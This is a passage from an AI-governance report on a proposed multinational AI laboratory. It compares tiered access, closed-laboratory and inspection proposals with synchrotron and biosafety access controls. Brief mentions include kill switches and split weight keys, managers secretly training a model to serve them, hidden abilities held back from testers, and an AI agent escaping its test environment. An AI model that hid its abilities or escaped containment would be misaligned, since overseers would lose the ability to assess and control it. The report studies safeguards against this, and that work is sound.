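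The blueprint has no procedure for reclassifying a programme like this. The leadership chooses a tier after the three-month incubation, when the programme has not yet produced anything to test. The 2024 report does give a criterion for models, which belong in the restricted tier if they cross a risk threshold, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has. The programme director has a reason not to request that test, because the programme could lose most of its partners if it moved to the restricted tier.

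CFG has several partial answers. The outside reviews at checkpoints would catch some cases. A Safety and Security Framework would set capability thresholds in advance, each with stricter rules on security and release. An expert board and the director of security would be responsible for making sure staff follow it. CFG also wants a culture where staff share information by default and where hiding it without a clear security reason could end a programme.

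All of this helps the laboratory notice the danger, but it does little about the copies in four countries. If the programme moved in-house, the universities would still have their copies and the students would still remember the training method. The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by keeping the weights of every large model on its own machines from the first day, even in the open tier, and letting its partners work through an interface that gives them deep access. It could then cut off that access if a test went badly. The drawback is that the open tier would be less open than its name suggests, at least until each model had passed its tests.

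Projects also need a way to move from the restricted tier to the open one. A restricted programme may turn out to be harmless, or its results may become public elsewhere, and the blueprint has no procedure for that either.

### Would the restricted tier keep growing?

If the thresholds stay fixed while models improve, more of the laboratory's work will cross them every year. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that the success rate of AI agents on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. If only an exceptional model could reach a threshold at the start of a programme, almost every new model might reach it before the programme was half over.

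Juijn and colleagues foresaw some of this. In one of their scenarios, the laboratory begins by building on other developers' open models and later moves its most capable work into the restricted tier. They also thought this tier might eventually need SL5, or the laboratory might have to add a third, more secure tier.

The alternative is to judge a model by how much danger it adds beyond the models anyone can already download. The laboratory could then release a restricted model once equally dangerous ones were freely available, possibly quite soon. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites an estimate that the best open models are about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Judging by added danger is the more sensible test for a single institution, but each developer can use the others' releases to justify its own.

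Thresholds are not the only pressure to restrict models. An official may face an inquiry for wrongly releasing a model, but will probably hear only a few complaints from researchers for wrongly restricting one. The laboratory would also have a financial incentive to restrict models. CFG expects licensing to help pay for research and thinks hosted services could bring in more than the programmes cost, whereas open models would earn no such fees. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff budget for foundational research, including interpretability, but the laboratory could meet that requirement with projects that nobody outside was allowed to see.

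CFG mainly proposes to handle changes of this size through a Responsible Governance Plan, which would list triggers for changing the laboratory's rules and what happens when each is reached. If models became extremely dangerous, for instance, the plan might require security clearances for many more staff, or more centralised work. The members would approve these steps beforehand, which is better than negotiating them during a crisis, when each government knows exactly what it stands to lose.

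The plan depends on well-chosen triggers, but the blueprint does not specify them. Someone must also have the authority to declare that a trigger has been reached. More importantly for tier growth, all of CFG's example triggers add controls. The plan would be more balanced if it also had triggers for removing controls, such as a date on which every restriction lapses unless the laboratory renews it and gives a reason.

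### Would partial members accept their place?

CFG compares its membership tiers to CERN's, which include associate members and observers as well as full members. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country with a lesser status at CERN has less influence but can still read the published findings. A partial member of CFG's laboratory would have neither a vote nor access to its most important work.

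A partial member would depend on hosted services for the strongest models it was allowed to use, and a host can switch those off. European governments saw this happen in June 2026, when the United States suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). The United States lifted the controls within weeks, but a partial member would run the same risk with the European laboratory.

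Researchers in these countries might also be the last to get access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how structured access can avoid entrenching inequalities between research groups. A laboratory that gave deep access mainly to institutions it already knew would tend to favour rich countries with established AI departments.

CFG answers that partial membership costs less and need not be permanent. The laboratory would publish its admission criteria, and an existing member would guide each applicant through the process as its "champion", an arrangement CFG takes from a digital trade agreement involving Singapore. Juijn and colleagues would make the open tier easy to join and set stricter conditions for the restricted one, including on the rule of law. This is a reasonable offer to a country that could meet the conditions in a few years, but less useful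 to one that the full members distrust for foreign policy reasons, because better cybersecurity will not remove that distrust.

The laboratory is only a proposal, so no government has had to decide whether to accept these terms. The terms would be easier to accept if partial members had a guaranteed share of computing time and a right to notice and reasons before the laboratory withdrew a service. However, the laboratory would need an exception for emergencies, and partial members would have no vote on what counts as an emergency.

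## The case for a closed joint laboratory, and for inspection instead

CFG's tiered laboratory depends on an internal boundary that staff and managers would cross every day. Some people think the most capable models are too dangerous to keep near open research. They would secure the whole laboratory, and some would also forbid anyone else to build such models. Others would rather not build a joint laboratory, and want governments to agree on limits for AI and send international inspectors to check that developers comply with those limits.

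### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Ian Hogarth proposed an early version of the closed laboratory, which an essay in Lawfare calls the "Island model". A joint international laboratory would study superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in a highly secure facility. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) develops a similar idea in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would make cloud companies refuse any training run outside MAGIC above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would stop exporting AI chips to countries that did not comply.

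That limit was low even in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. The EUROPA consortium's open model would probably exceed it too, even if only a tenth of the model's parameters were active at a time.

MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into separate groups. They would go through background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left.

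These rules protect know-how as well as weights. For example, MAGIC might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller model that is easier to understand. If the method leaked, someone could use it to make the largest existing models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it with outside researchers, even those from member countries.

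Members would mostly receive the benefits of the research rather than the research itself. At first they would receive scientific results that had passed a safety check, such as new medical treatments. Later, they would share the income from more general systems. The public would benefit through their governments, and companies could still build specialised AI, for instance to read medical scans. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including many countries may conflict with security. As a compromise, they propose that as many countries as possible join the ban, but that only a few people take part in the most advanced research.

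The case for MAGIC depends heavily on the ban, but the proposal does not discuss how to get governments to accept it. Without a ban, a closed laboratory is just another developer with better security. EFAI's seven governments could secure the entire laboratory, but this would do nothing about equally dangerous models elsewhere.

### Brundage: secure weights without a secret project

In late 2024, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, proposed a less secretive version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants companies and governments to build up a joint civilian project until it leads the world in AI. They would begin by designing chips and data centres that meet SL5, the top of RAND's security scale. Next they would pool their safety research, and only then combine their computers and training methods to build more capable models. Brundage expects that thieves would soon steal the results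 if they pooled their methods first.

Brundage wants to keep the weights secret but not the organisation. An organisation that hides its work gets too little outside criticism of its security, and other countries may think it is trying to race ahead of them. The project would therefore be open about who can see or change its models, and it would protect whistleblowers. Brundage would also try giving each group of staff only part of the know-how, so that a defector could not take everything, but concedes that this might go too far if it made the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

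Outside scientists could study the strongest models through special interfaces or by visiting the site. The plan is therefore less closed than MAGIC, and it would need many of the mechanisms that CFG proposes for its restricted tier.

Member companies would test one another's models and eventually share training methods. Governments and the public would have a say in how the models behave and how much risk to accept. The public would also get published research and access to the models. That access might include limited remote use of the strongest model, freer use of weaker ones, and eventually downloadable weights for some of the weaker ones. Brundage is undecided about military use and about who may sell what the project creates.

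At least one head of a leading company is open to something like this. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his answer as "I think so" and reports that he had long hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. The main difficulty would be getting every other company to agree.

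### Who would control the only laboratory?

If one laboratory has the only highly capable AI, whoever controls that laboratory could gain enormous military and economic power. The host state might seize the computers, or a dominant member might use its votes to get its way. The managers could secretly train the model to serve them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a joint project could also become powerful compared with any one of its founding states.

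Brundage calls for "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". More serious decisions would need approval from more parties. Some decisions might go to randomly selected people, who would have no company or government to protect.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes voting shares for such an arrangement, which it models on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founding countries would hold 15 per cent between them. Other countries could acquire most of the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them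 but not make them alone.

The margin is thin. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent set aside for new investors, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The only formal limit on the United States would then be that six of the nine founders must agree.

Votes would not physically stop a government from taking over a data centre on its own soil. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Encryption should protect a stored model better than one in daily use, because chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Brundage noted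 in 2024 that full-size models did not fit in the protected parts of existing chips. Each government with a key or a switch would also be another target for spies.

Countries that followed the rules without joining would get a fraction of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would also get votes and the right to buy the most advanced chips. In return, they would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

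Belfield, who also favours a US-led project with allies, expects even less power-sharing. The United States would probably make the decisions and consult its partners, who could object or leave. But a threat to leave would carry little weight from a country that has given up training its own models and depends on the project for chips. It would carry more from the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for chip production.

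A joint project would probably still be safer than one government building AGI alone, the alternative Forethought and Belfield fear most. It is less clear that a joint project would be safer than several well-regulated companies, and Forethought also has doubts about this. The objection applies mainly to laboratories with a monopoly. EFAI would not have one, so closing it would raise less concern about power, but would still make it harder for the public to supervise.

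### Recruits, spies and public trust

Belfield writes that staff under the top security levels might work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and sex lives, and need permission to attend a conference abroad. Many government facilities also require citizenship, which would be awkward for a multinational laboratory. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make it much harder to recruit and keep researchers.

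Forethought thinks that some talented people would accept strict security more readily in an international project than in a purely American one. That may be true, but many of them would still prefer to work for an open laboratory or a private company. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would also rule out the new companies that EFAI's founders hope for.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, and the military hid its purpose from the public during the war. But the military did not hide the project from the Soviet Union. Belfield names several of the Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. The example suggests that strict secrecy can hide a project from voters more reliably than from a determined foreign state.

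Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Belfield blames it in part for the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly feared that they had fallen behind the Soviet Union. Too few people could check the claims. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. In a laboratory this closed, oversight would mean trusting a few security-cleared representatives.

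### Red lines first, inspectors next

Some campaigners regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that the new laboratory governments might fund would lag behind the leading companies and do little for safety. They think it would help if all the leading companies stopped competing and merged their work, but they consider that unrealistic. The campaigners instead want states to agree on red lines, or things that no AI developer may do, and an inspectorate to enforce them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

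The argument has two premises. One is that AI could cause a catastrophe within months or years, so there is no time to build a new research institution. The other is that safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix.

The idea has some political support. Nobel laureates signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in 2025. According to *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, France has since urged the UN Security Council to govern frontier AI as the world governed nuclear technology after 1945.

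The second premise is only partly convincing, because a ban on models that help people make biological weapons needs a reliable test for that ability, and developing one takes research. The first premise is also a problem for the inspectorate. By Belfield's account, the IAEA began work in 1957, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed about ten years later, and the model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. If catastrophe is a few years away, an inspectorate that develops at that pace will come too late, and preventing the catastrophe would depend mostly on red lines that no one could yet check.

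Belfield has a more detailed plan and does not see the two institutions as rivals. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor large AI projects and help poorer countries benefit from the technology. This could work because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced, and many steps in making them each depend on one to three companies. Countries that refused inspection would lose access to new chips.

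Inspectors could do much of the monitoring without seeing a model. They could send coded challenges to chips in a data centre and time the replies, which would show whether the chips were busy but not what they were computing. They could also visit and check a random selection of chips for tampering. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better methods let developers train powerful models with fewer chips, or with chips spread over many sites.

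In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (June 2025), Brundage supports an inspectorate but doubts that it would be enough. Hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and countries went to war anyway. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but they might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. There may also be little time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, while a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even seconds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

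### Inspectors need access too

Limits on computing power are the easiest to inspect. But if a red line concerns what a model can do, inspectors would have to run dangerous-capability evaluations and handle the hazardous material that comes with them. Belfield thinks testers may also need the model's weights. Brundage argues that other countries will trust the findings only if the inspectorate has "a highly international staff".

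An inspectorate would share a laboratory's problem of giving people from many countries access to dangerous models. In one respect its problem is worse, because inspectors may come from a rival state, while a laboratory's members have chosen to work together. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar worries. Belfield expects the agency would probably have to start with American allies and leave out China, partly because of fears about espionage. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back a laboratory together, but Belfield considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable.

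Inspection does have practical advantages over a joint laboratory. It needs fewer people for shorter periods, and they do not have to build on what they learn. International teams already inspect the laboratories that keep smallpox virus. For AI, the host country's staff could run the tests and show foreign inspectors only the scores. The inspectors would need some way to confirm that the staff had tested the right model and had not held back its abilities. Brundage hopes AI auditors could eventually do some of this work, but thinks nobody yet knows for which risks they could do it.

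Inspectors would also need somewhere to develop their tests and practise on powerful models before inspecting other facilities. A shared laboratory would be an obvious place for this, provided it could hold those models safely.

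## Can access be screened project by project? Evidence from synchrotrons

A shared AI laboratory needs a way to decide who may do what inside it, whether its users are researchers or inspectors. Synchrotron facilities have made such decisions for decades. They let scientists from many countries use expensive equipment and bring their own samples, and they check each experiment before it starts.

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. Magnets steer electrons round the ring at almost the speed of light, and the electrons give off X-rays as they turn. The X-rays pass into beamlines, the experimental stations around the ring, where scientists use them to work out the shape of a protein or watch a metal crack. The European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble and the UK's Diamond Light Source are user facilities, where outside scientists apply for time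 on the beamlines.

### One experiment at the ESRF

Suppose a chemist in Kraków wants to see how a new battery electrode cracks as it charges. ESRF's *Proposal Submission Guide* requires the chemist to submit a proposal form, a project description and a form for each type of sample. A panel of outside specialists judges the science. The panel also sees how the team used its beam time over the past five years, and will probably reject the proposal if a report on an earlier experiment is missing. The panel can be strict because most beamlines have more applicants than they have time for.

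The ESRF's Safety Group assesses the same proposal separately and gives it a colour, according to ESRF's *Safety for Users*. Green, yellow and red all mean approval, at rising levels of risk. Blue means the group needs more information, and the ESRF will not schedule the experiment until the group has decided. Black means refusal. A battery with a flammable electrolyte might get a yellow, and the chemist would then have to write a risk analysis.

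Six to eight weeks before the experiment, the chemist receives an invitation and the name of a local contact, a scientist who knows the beamline and will help with the work (ESRF, *Your Experiment*). Everyone on the team, including remote participants, takes online safety training and signs a safety declaration for each experiment.

The Safety Group then checks the experiment again. The team registers the samples it is bringing, and the group gives the session its own colour. The experiment can go ahead only after the group issues a Safety Approval Form. This second check is useful because plans change between the proposal and the visit.

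Other synchrotrons have similar rules. *Declare all safety information in DUO* explains that MAX IV in Sweden reassesses an experiment's risk category each time the user changes the declared samples or chemicals. ALBA in Spain sends each proposal to the beamline scientists, the scientific committee and a safety officer, according to its *Safety terms for the proposal submission*. Users of the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago submit a safety form two weeks ahead, or six to eight weeks ahead if the risk is high, according to *Returning to APS*. The form can list only people who already have a badge number.

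Beam time comes in eight-hour shifts, usually in multiples of three, so our chemist might get a day or two. Interlocks help enforce some of the rules. If someone opens a door to a room where a powerful laser is running, a shutter cuts off the beam. Afterwards, the team writes an experiment report, and the ESRF publishes the project's title and abstract. The team normally has the data to itself for three years before they become public.

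### Free for those who publish

The chemist pays nothing for the beam but is supposed to publish the results. A company that wants to keep its results secret can buy beam time instead. User facilities at American national laboratories work similarly, charging nothing for open research and full cost for proprietary work.

The facility can enforce this without going to court, because scientists who want to come back have to account for their last visit. An AI laboratory that gives away computing time could do the same. EFAI, for example, could require researchers to report what their last GPU hours produced before giving them more.

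But the bargain links secrecy to payment, which would be a mistake for hazardous research. A company could pay to keep its results private and then find that its model is good at hacking power companies. An academic with free access might find an easy way to remove a model's safeguards, and requiring them to publish the method would be harmful. An AI laboratory would do better to require every user, including those who pay, to submit a confidential report to its safety office, and to decide on publication separately.

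### Dangerous samples

The ESRF sorts biological samples into four classes under French rules. Class 1 agents do not cause disease in people. Class 2 agents can cause disease but are unlikely to spread, and a vaccine or treatment is widely available. Class 3 agents cause serious disease and may well spread, though doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Class 4 agents have no vaccine or effective treatment.

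The ESRF accepts class 1 biological work. It allows class 2 only if the chance of contaminating workers or the environment is negligible, and it always grades these experiments red and draws up a strict protocol. It does not accept classes 3 and 4, which require high-containment laboratories. In biology, the ESRF therefore mostly follows the policy of excluding hazardous work, with a narrow exception that its Safety Group controls.

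The ESRF's procedure for natural or depleted uranium from abroad is closer to bookkeeping. The sender certifies the sample's mass, chemical composition and radioactivity, and a recognised carrier delivers it to the Safety Group. If the group's measurements don't match the certificate, the ESRF sends the sample back. Otherwise the group keeps it in a cabinet until the experiment starts, then measures it again before returning it to its owner. The second measurement gives the group a good chance of noticing if any uranium is missing.

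CERN uses layers of physical barriers around its accelerators. Visitors need a badge to enter the site, and they also need safety training, a radiation dosimeter and specific permission to enter underground areas. At the Large Hadron Collider, people enter one at a time through a booth that checks their identity with an iris scan. For some kinds of access, each person also takes a key, and the operators cannot restart the beam until every key is back in its panel.

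These systems are impressive, but they protect people from the equipment and the samples. An AI laboratory would mostly have to stop people from misusing its equipment. The ESRF's biological classes come from rules on protecting workers, so an experiment could be graded green because it is safe for everyone in the building and still produce a result that helps someone make a weapon.

Some synchrotrons consider where a project's materials and results might end up. To comply with American export rules, *NSLS-II User Access for National Security, Space Agencies and Defense* (Hill, 2022) restricted what staff and users of a New York synchrotron could send there in connection with defence, space or national security research.

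### How American laboratories screen foreigners

Several of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories run synchrotrons. The department screens foreign scientists by nationality and by the subject they want to work on. Both kinds of screening have become stricter since 2024.

Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, starting in April 2025. The ban exempts permanent residents of the United States, and the government can grant individual waivers, according to Ambrose (2024), *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. Congress did not adopt a proposal by then-Senator Marco Rubio to cover all 17 Department of Energy national laboratories. The department's Jeremy Ison reported that everyone covered by the ban had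 lost access except three people who received waivers, but he did not give the total number (Ison, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*).

The main rules for the other laboratories are in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), a March 2026 order. Each request must state what information or technology the person wants to use, which area they will enter and why. Reviewers compare it with a "risk matrix" of sensitive technologies, which according to Ison includes AI. If a citizen of a "country of risk" such as China wants to work in a restricted field, the laboratory must explain how this would benefit the United States. Counterintelligence officers then vet the applicant, and an under secretary or a delegate makes the final decision.

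Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* also requires review of unclassified work that involves information about weaknesses in computer systems. This requirement might well cover records of an AI model's successful attacks on real software.

The order is less strict about open science, exempting requests for information that is public or due to be published, provided the subject is not sensitive. Countries in a formal joint project, such as an international neutrino experiment, can receive the information the partners have agreed to share, with no separate request for each person. A shared AI laboratory could use a similar rule for its members. The order also exempts IAEA inspections, which suggests that a government with strict rules on foreigners can still admit international inspectors when it has agreed to them in advance.

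Another exemption is harder to justify for AI. Scientists who do research under a user agreement at most of the department's user facilities are exempt from review against the risk matrix, even if they come from a country of risk. This makes sense for a visitor studying a crystal, but the department's big open supercomputers are user facilities too, so on a plain reading the exemption also covers people who train AI models on them. Other checks still apply, and the computing centres have their own rules.

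#### What the checks cost

Since December 2025, visitors to Berkeley Lab in California from countries on the department's sensitive list have needed approval before they arrive. The laboratory asks for 60 days' notice, and Berkeley Lab (2026) reports that reviews take almost that long. Each visit needs its own approval, and approval at one national laboratory does not carry over to another. However, some scientists from sensitive countries can start work at a user facility while their review is under way. Only people with a laboratory email address can open the list of sensitive countries.

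Berkeley Lab told its staff that since September 2026 it has also had to register visitors from all other countries. These visitors don't have to wait for approval, but the paperwork takes about 21 days.

Delays like these would be a serious problem for AI testing. Charnock and colleagues found that two outside evaluators had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models, so a 60-day check for each visit could take eight times as long as the work. A laboratory would have to vet its testers well before it had a model for them to test. The American order partly allows for this, since approval for a longer stay can last up to two years, or four if the country, area and subject are all non-sensitive.

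#### Would a ban be better?

Some members of Congress think these checks are far too weak. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Tom Cotton and Mike Lee counted about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals at the national laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. In January, Cotton and other senators had asked for a ban on Chinese nationals at the laboratories, partly to protect American AI, according to *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon has described a bill that would bar citizens of five countries from all 17 laboratories unless they had a waiver.

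The senators mainly argue that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the country's intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. If so, even an honest scientist with an excellent record poses a risk that background checks can't remove. This is a reasonable worry about people whose families the Chinese state can reach. Ison accepts that the threat is real and that unclassified research can be risky, but wants the strictest controls only where the risk is highest, and thinks a blanket ban could damage American science. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) make a similar case in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. They think American AI companies can protect national security and still recruit the best researchers abroad if they vet people according to risk.

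The figures do not settle the argument, because the letter reports how many Chinese scientists had access but not how many misused it or what American science would have lost without them. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that citizens of China and Russia made up more than 8,000 of about 40,000 foreigners with access in the 2023 fiscal year, so a ban would affect a large share of the laboratories' foreign scientists.

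Nationality is also a crude guide to loyalty. A ban on Soviet citizens would not have kept Klaus Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project. It may still be sensible for a laboratory holding a very dangerous model to refuse people whom a hostile government could easily pressure. For ordinary work in the open tier, a nationality ban would exclude many useful scientists and protect little that they could not read about later.

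### SESAME and its hostile members

SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan, takes almost the opposite approach to nationality. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey, according to ESRF (2026). When SESAME opened in 2017, Middle East Eye noted that Iran did not recognise Israel, and that Turkey and Cyprus had no diplomatic relations with each other.

The project has continued through assassinations and war. *From dreams to beams*, by Rabinovici (2023), one of the founders, puts the time from breaking ground to the official opening at 14 years. During that time, assassins killed two Iranian scientists who were working on the project. Iran and Israel were both still members at the time of the May 2026 meeting, although the region was at war. The United States and Iran signed a deal in June meant to end the fighting (Al-Monitor, *US, Israel nukes brought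 no advantage in Mideast war talks*, 2026), but American strikes on Iran continued in July (Jordan Times, *US strikes hit Iranian city home to nuclear plant*, 2026).

Scientists from SESAME's member countries don't necessarily work closely together. A user interviewed in Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024) had shared a guest house with an Iranian researcher and had good encounters with people from countries in conflict with Israel. But Horizons called SESAME's contribution to peace "a drop in the ocean", because the facility has few beamlines and many of its staff go home to Amman in the afternoon. GeekWire found in 2019 that some Palestinian researchers had stayed away, some because they couldn't afford the trip and others because they did not want to seem to be collaborating with Israelis.

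SESAME is good evidence that hostile governments can pay for and run a laboratory together for years, but much weaker evidence that they could share dangerous work. An Israeli official has little to fear if an Iranian chemist gets a better picture of a protein. If the shared machine were an AI model that could find flaws in Israel's water systems, each government would probably want to keep the other away from it. The open tier of an AI laboratory could perhaps resemble SESAME, but its restricted tier could not unless the members trusted each other far more.

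### What an AI laboratory could copy

The most useful idea is to review the project as well as the person. In place of a synchrotron's sample form, an AI researcher could fill in a form for each model. If someone wanted to train a restricted model a little further to see whether it has hidden hacking skills, the form would list the exact model version, the training data, the tools and network connections the model will have, and every file the researcher wants to take away. A scientific panel would decide whether the project deserves the computing time, and a safety office would decide whether it may run.

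The safety office should be able to stop an experiment that the scientific panel likes, as is possible at the ESRF. The software that assigns jobs to the laboratory's computers could also act like an interlock, refusing any job without a current approval so that a busy manager couldn't wave it through.

CFG's plan places a programme in a tier at the start and has no procedure for moving it later. The ESRF's second check and MAX IV's reassessments would help with this weakness. An AI laboratory could require a new review whenever the model, data or tools change significantly, or a test finds a new ability. It would need to exempt minor changes, because AI researchers may change their training data several times a day.

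Synchrotrons also let researchers use the equipment without handling it themselves. ESRF has a mail-in service where users send samples and beamline staff do the experiment. Similarly, an outside AI researcher could send in a test for the laboratory's staff to run on a restricted model, and the staff would review the results before returning them. This would be slower than direct access and less suitable for exploratory work, where each result suggests the next question, but it would be open to people who could not pass a security check.

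### Where the comparison breaks down

A synchrotron's safety office usually knows roughly what hazards a project involves. A chemist knows that an electrolyte is flammable, and official lists give the risk class of many microbes. There is no comparable list for AI models. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the hazard is what the experiment is meant to measure, so even an honest researcher can't declare it beforehand. The safety office would have to grade each project by its worst plausible result, which would put many harmless projects in the restricted tier at first.

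Samples are also easier to track than model weights. If a visitor stole part of a uranium sample, the Safety Group could detect the loss by measuring what was left, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. The laboratory would have to catch the copying as it happened or find traces of it in its records. It can reduce the danger by keeping the weights on its own machines and giving researchers time on the model, much as a synchrotron gives them time on a beam.

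Screening projects does not by itself control what researchers learn. Synchrotrons do most of their screening before an experiment and want the results to spread afterwards, so the chemist can take the data home to Kraków and share them with other laboratories. In the restricted tier of an AI laboratory, someone would also have to check what leaves, including logs, test results and draft papers. Even then, a visitor who has understood a new training method can take it home without carrying a file, and neither the ESRF's colour grades nor CERN's keys were designed to prevent that.

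## Can dangerous work be contained when scientists cross borders? Evidence from biology laboratories

The ESRF does not accept the most dangerous microbes, so scientists must study them in high-containment biology laboratories. These laboratories resemble a shared AI laboratory more than a synchrotron like the ESRF does. They store microbes that could kill many people if stolen, and their scientists often need foreign colleagues to study those microbes well.

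### Biosafety levels

Biology laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each with its own rules for the building, its equipment and the people inside.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, handwashing |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
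| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply and a disinfectant shower on the way out |

The required biosafety level (BSL) depends on the procedure as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance let hospital laboratories test patients' swabs at BSL-2, but anyone growing the virus needed BSL-3, because a culture contains far more of it. A laboratory therefore has to start with a risk assessment that covers the organism, the quantity, the planned work and the experience of the staff.

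These rules serve two purposes, which the United States Government (2026) defines separately in its latest policy on high-risk biology. Biosafety aims to prevent accidents, such as a researcher catching a disease or a virus leaking into the drains, while biosecurity aims to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. Locked doors help with both, but the two can conflict. For example, a sign naming the virus behind a door helps firefighters stay safe but also helps thieves find the virus.

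Biosecurity is a closer comparison than biosafety for model weights, which do no harm while stored on a disk. An AI agent that escaped its test environment would be more like a biosafety accident.

### Checking people and counting vials

Anyone in the United States who wants to keep Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria or certain other dangerous organisms and toxins has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The applicant lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered organisations, of which eight were approved to work at BSL-4.

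The FBI runs an electronic records check on each person, and the check is valid for three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, fewer than one in 200. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally and six had convictions for serious crimes. Four appealed unsuccessfully. The law also bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. It does not bar people solely for being Chinese citizens, so it is less strict about nationality than the rules at the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

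A records check can reveal a criminal past, but little about the intentions of someone with a clean record. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher whose job gave him legitimate access to the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from.

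The government has since added rules for Tier 1 agents, the ones most likely to cause mass casualties if misused. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. In practice, these assessments rely heavily on colleagues and managers reporting worrying behaviour.

Some high-containment laboratories also make people work in pairs. A partner can get help if a suit tears and can make it harder to steal a vial unnoticed. The FBI's case against Ivins drew on the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night. But pairing puts twice as many people in a dangerous room, and a partner helps against theft only if they understand what they are watching.

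Registered laboratories also keep inventories of their select agents and must report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024 the programme received nine reports of loss and none of theft. One laboratory found its missing material after telling the FBI, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as staff destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In two further cases, laboratories found material that was not in the inventory or was outside its registered space. These figures are reassuring about theft, but they also show that even inventories of physical objects contain mistakes.

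#### When the work changes

The select agent rules deal better than CFG's blueprint with research that becomes more dangerous after it starts. A registered laboratory needs approval to change its plans. In 2024 the programme reviewed and approved 960 amendments, 551 of which changed the description of existing work. A few especially risky experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to an important drug, need separate permission.

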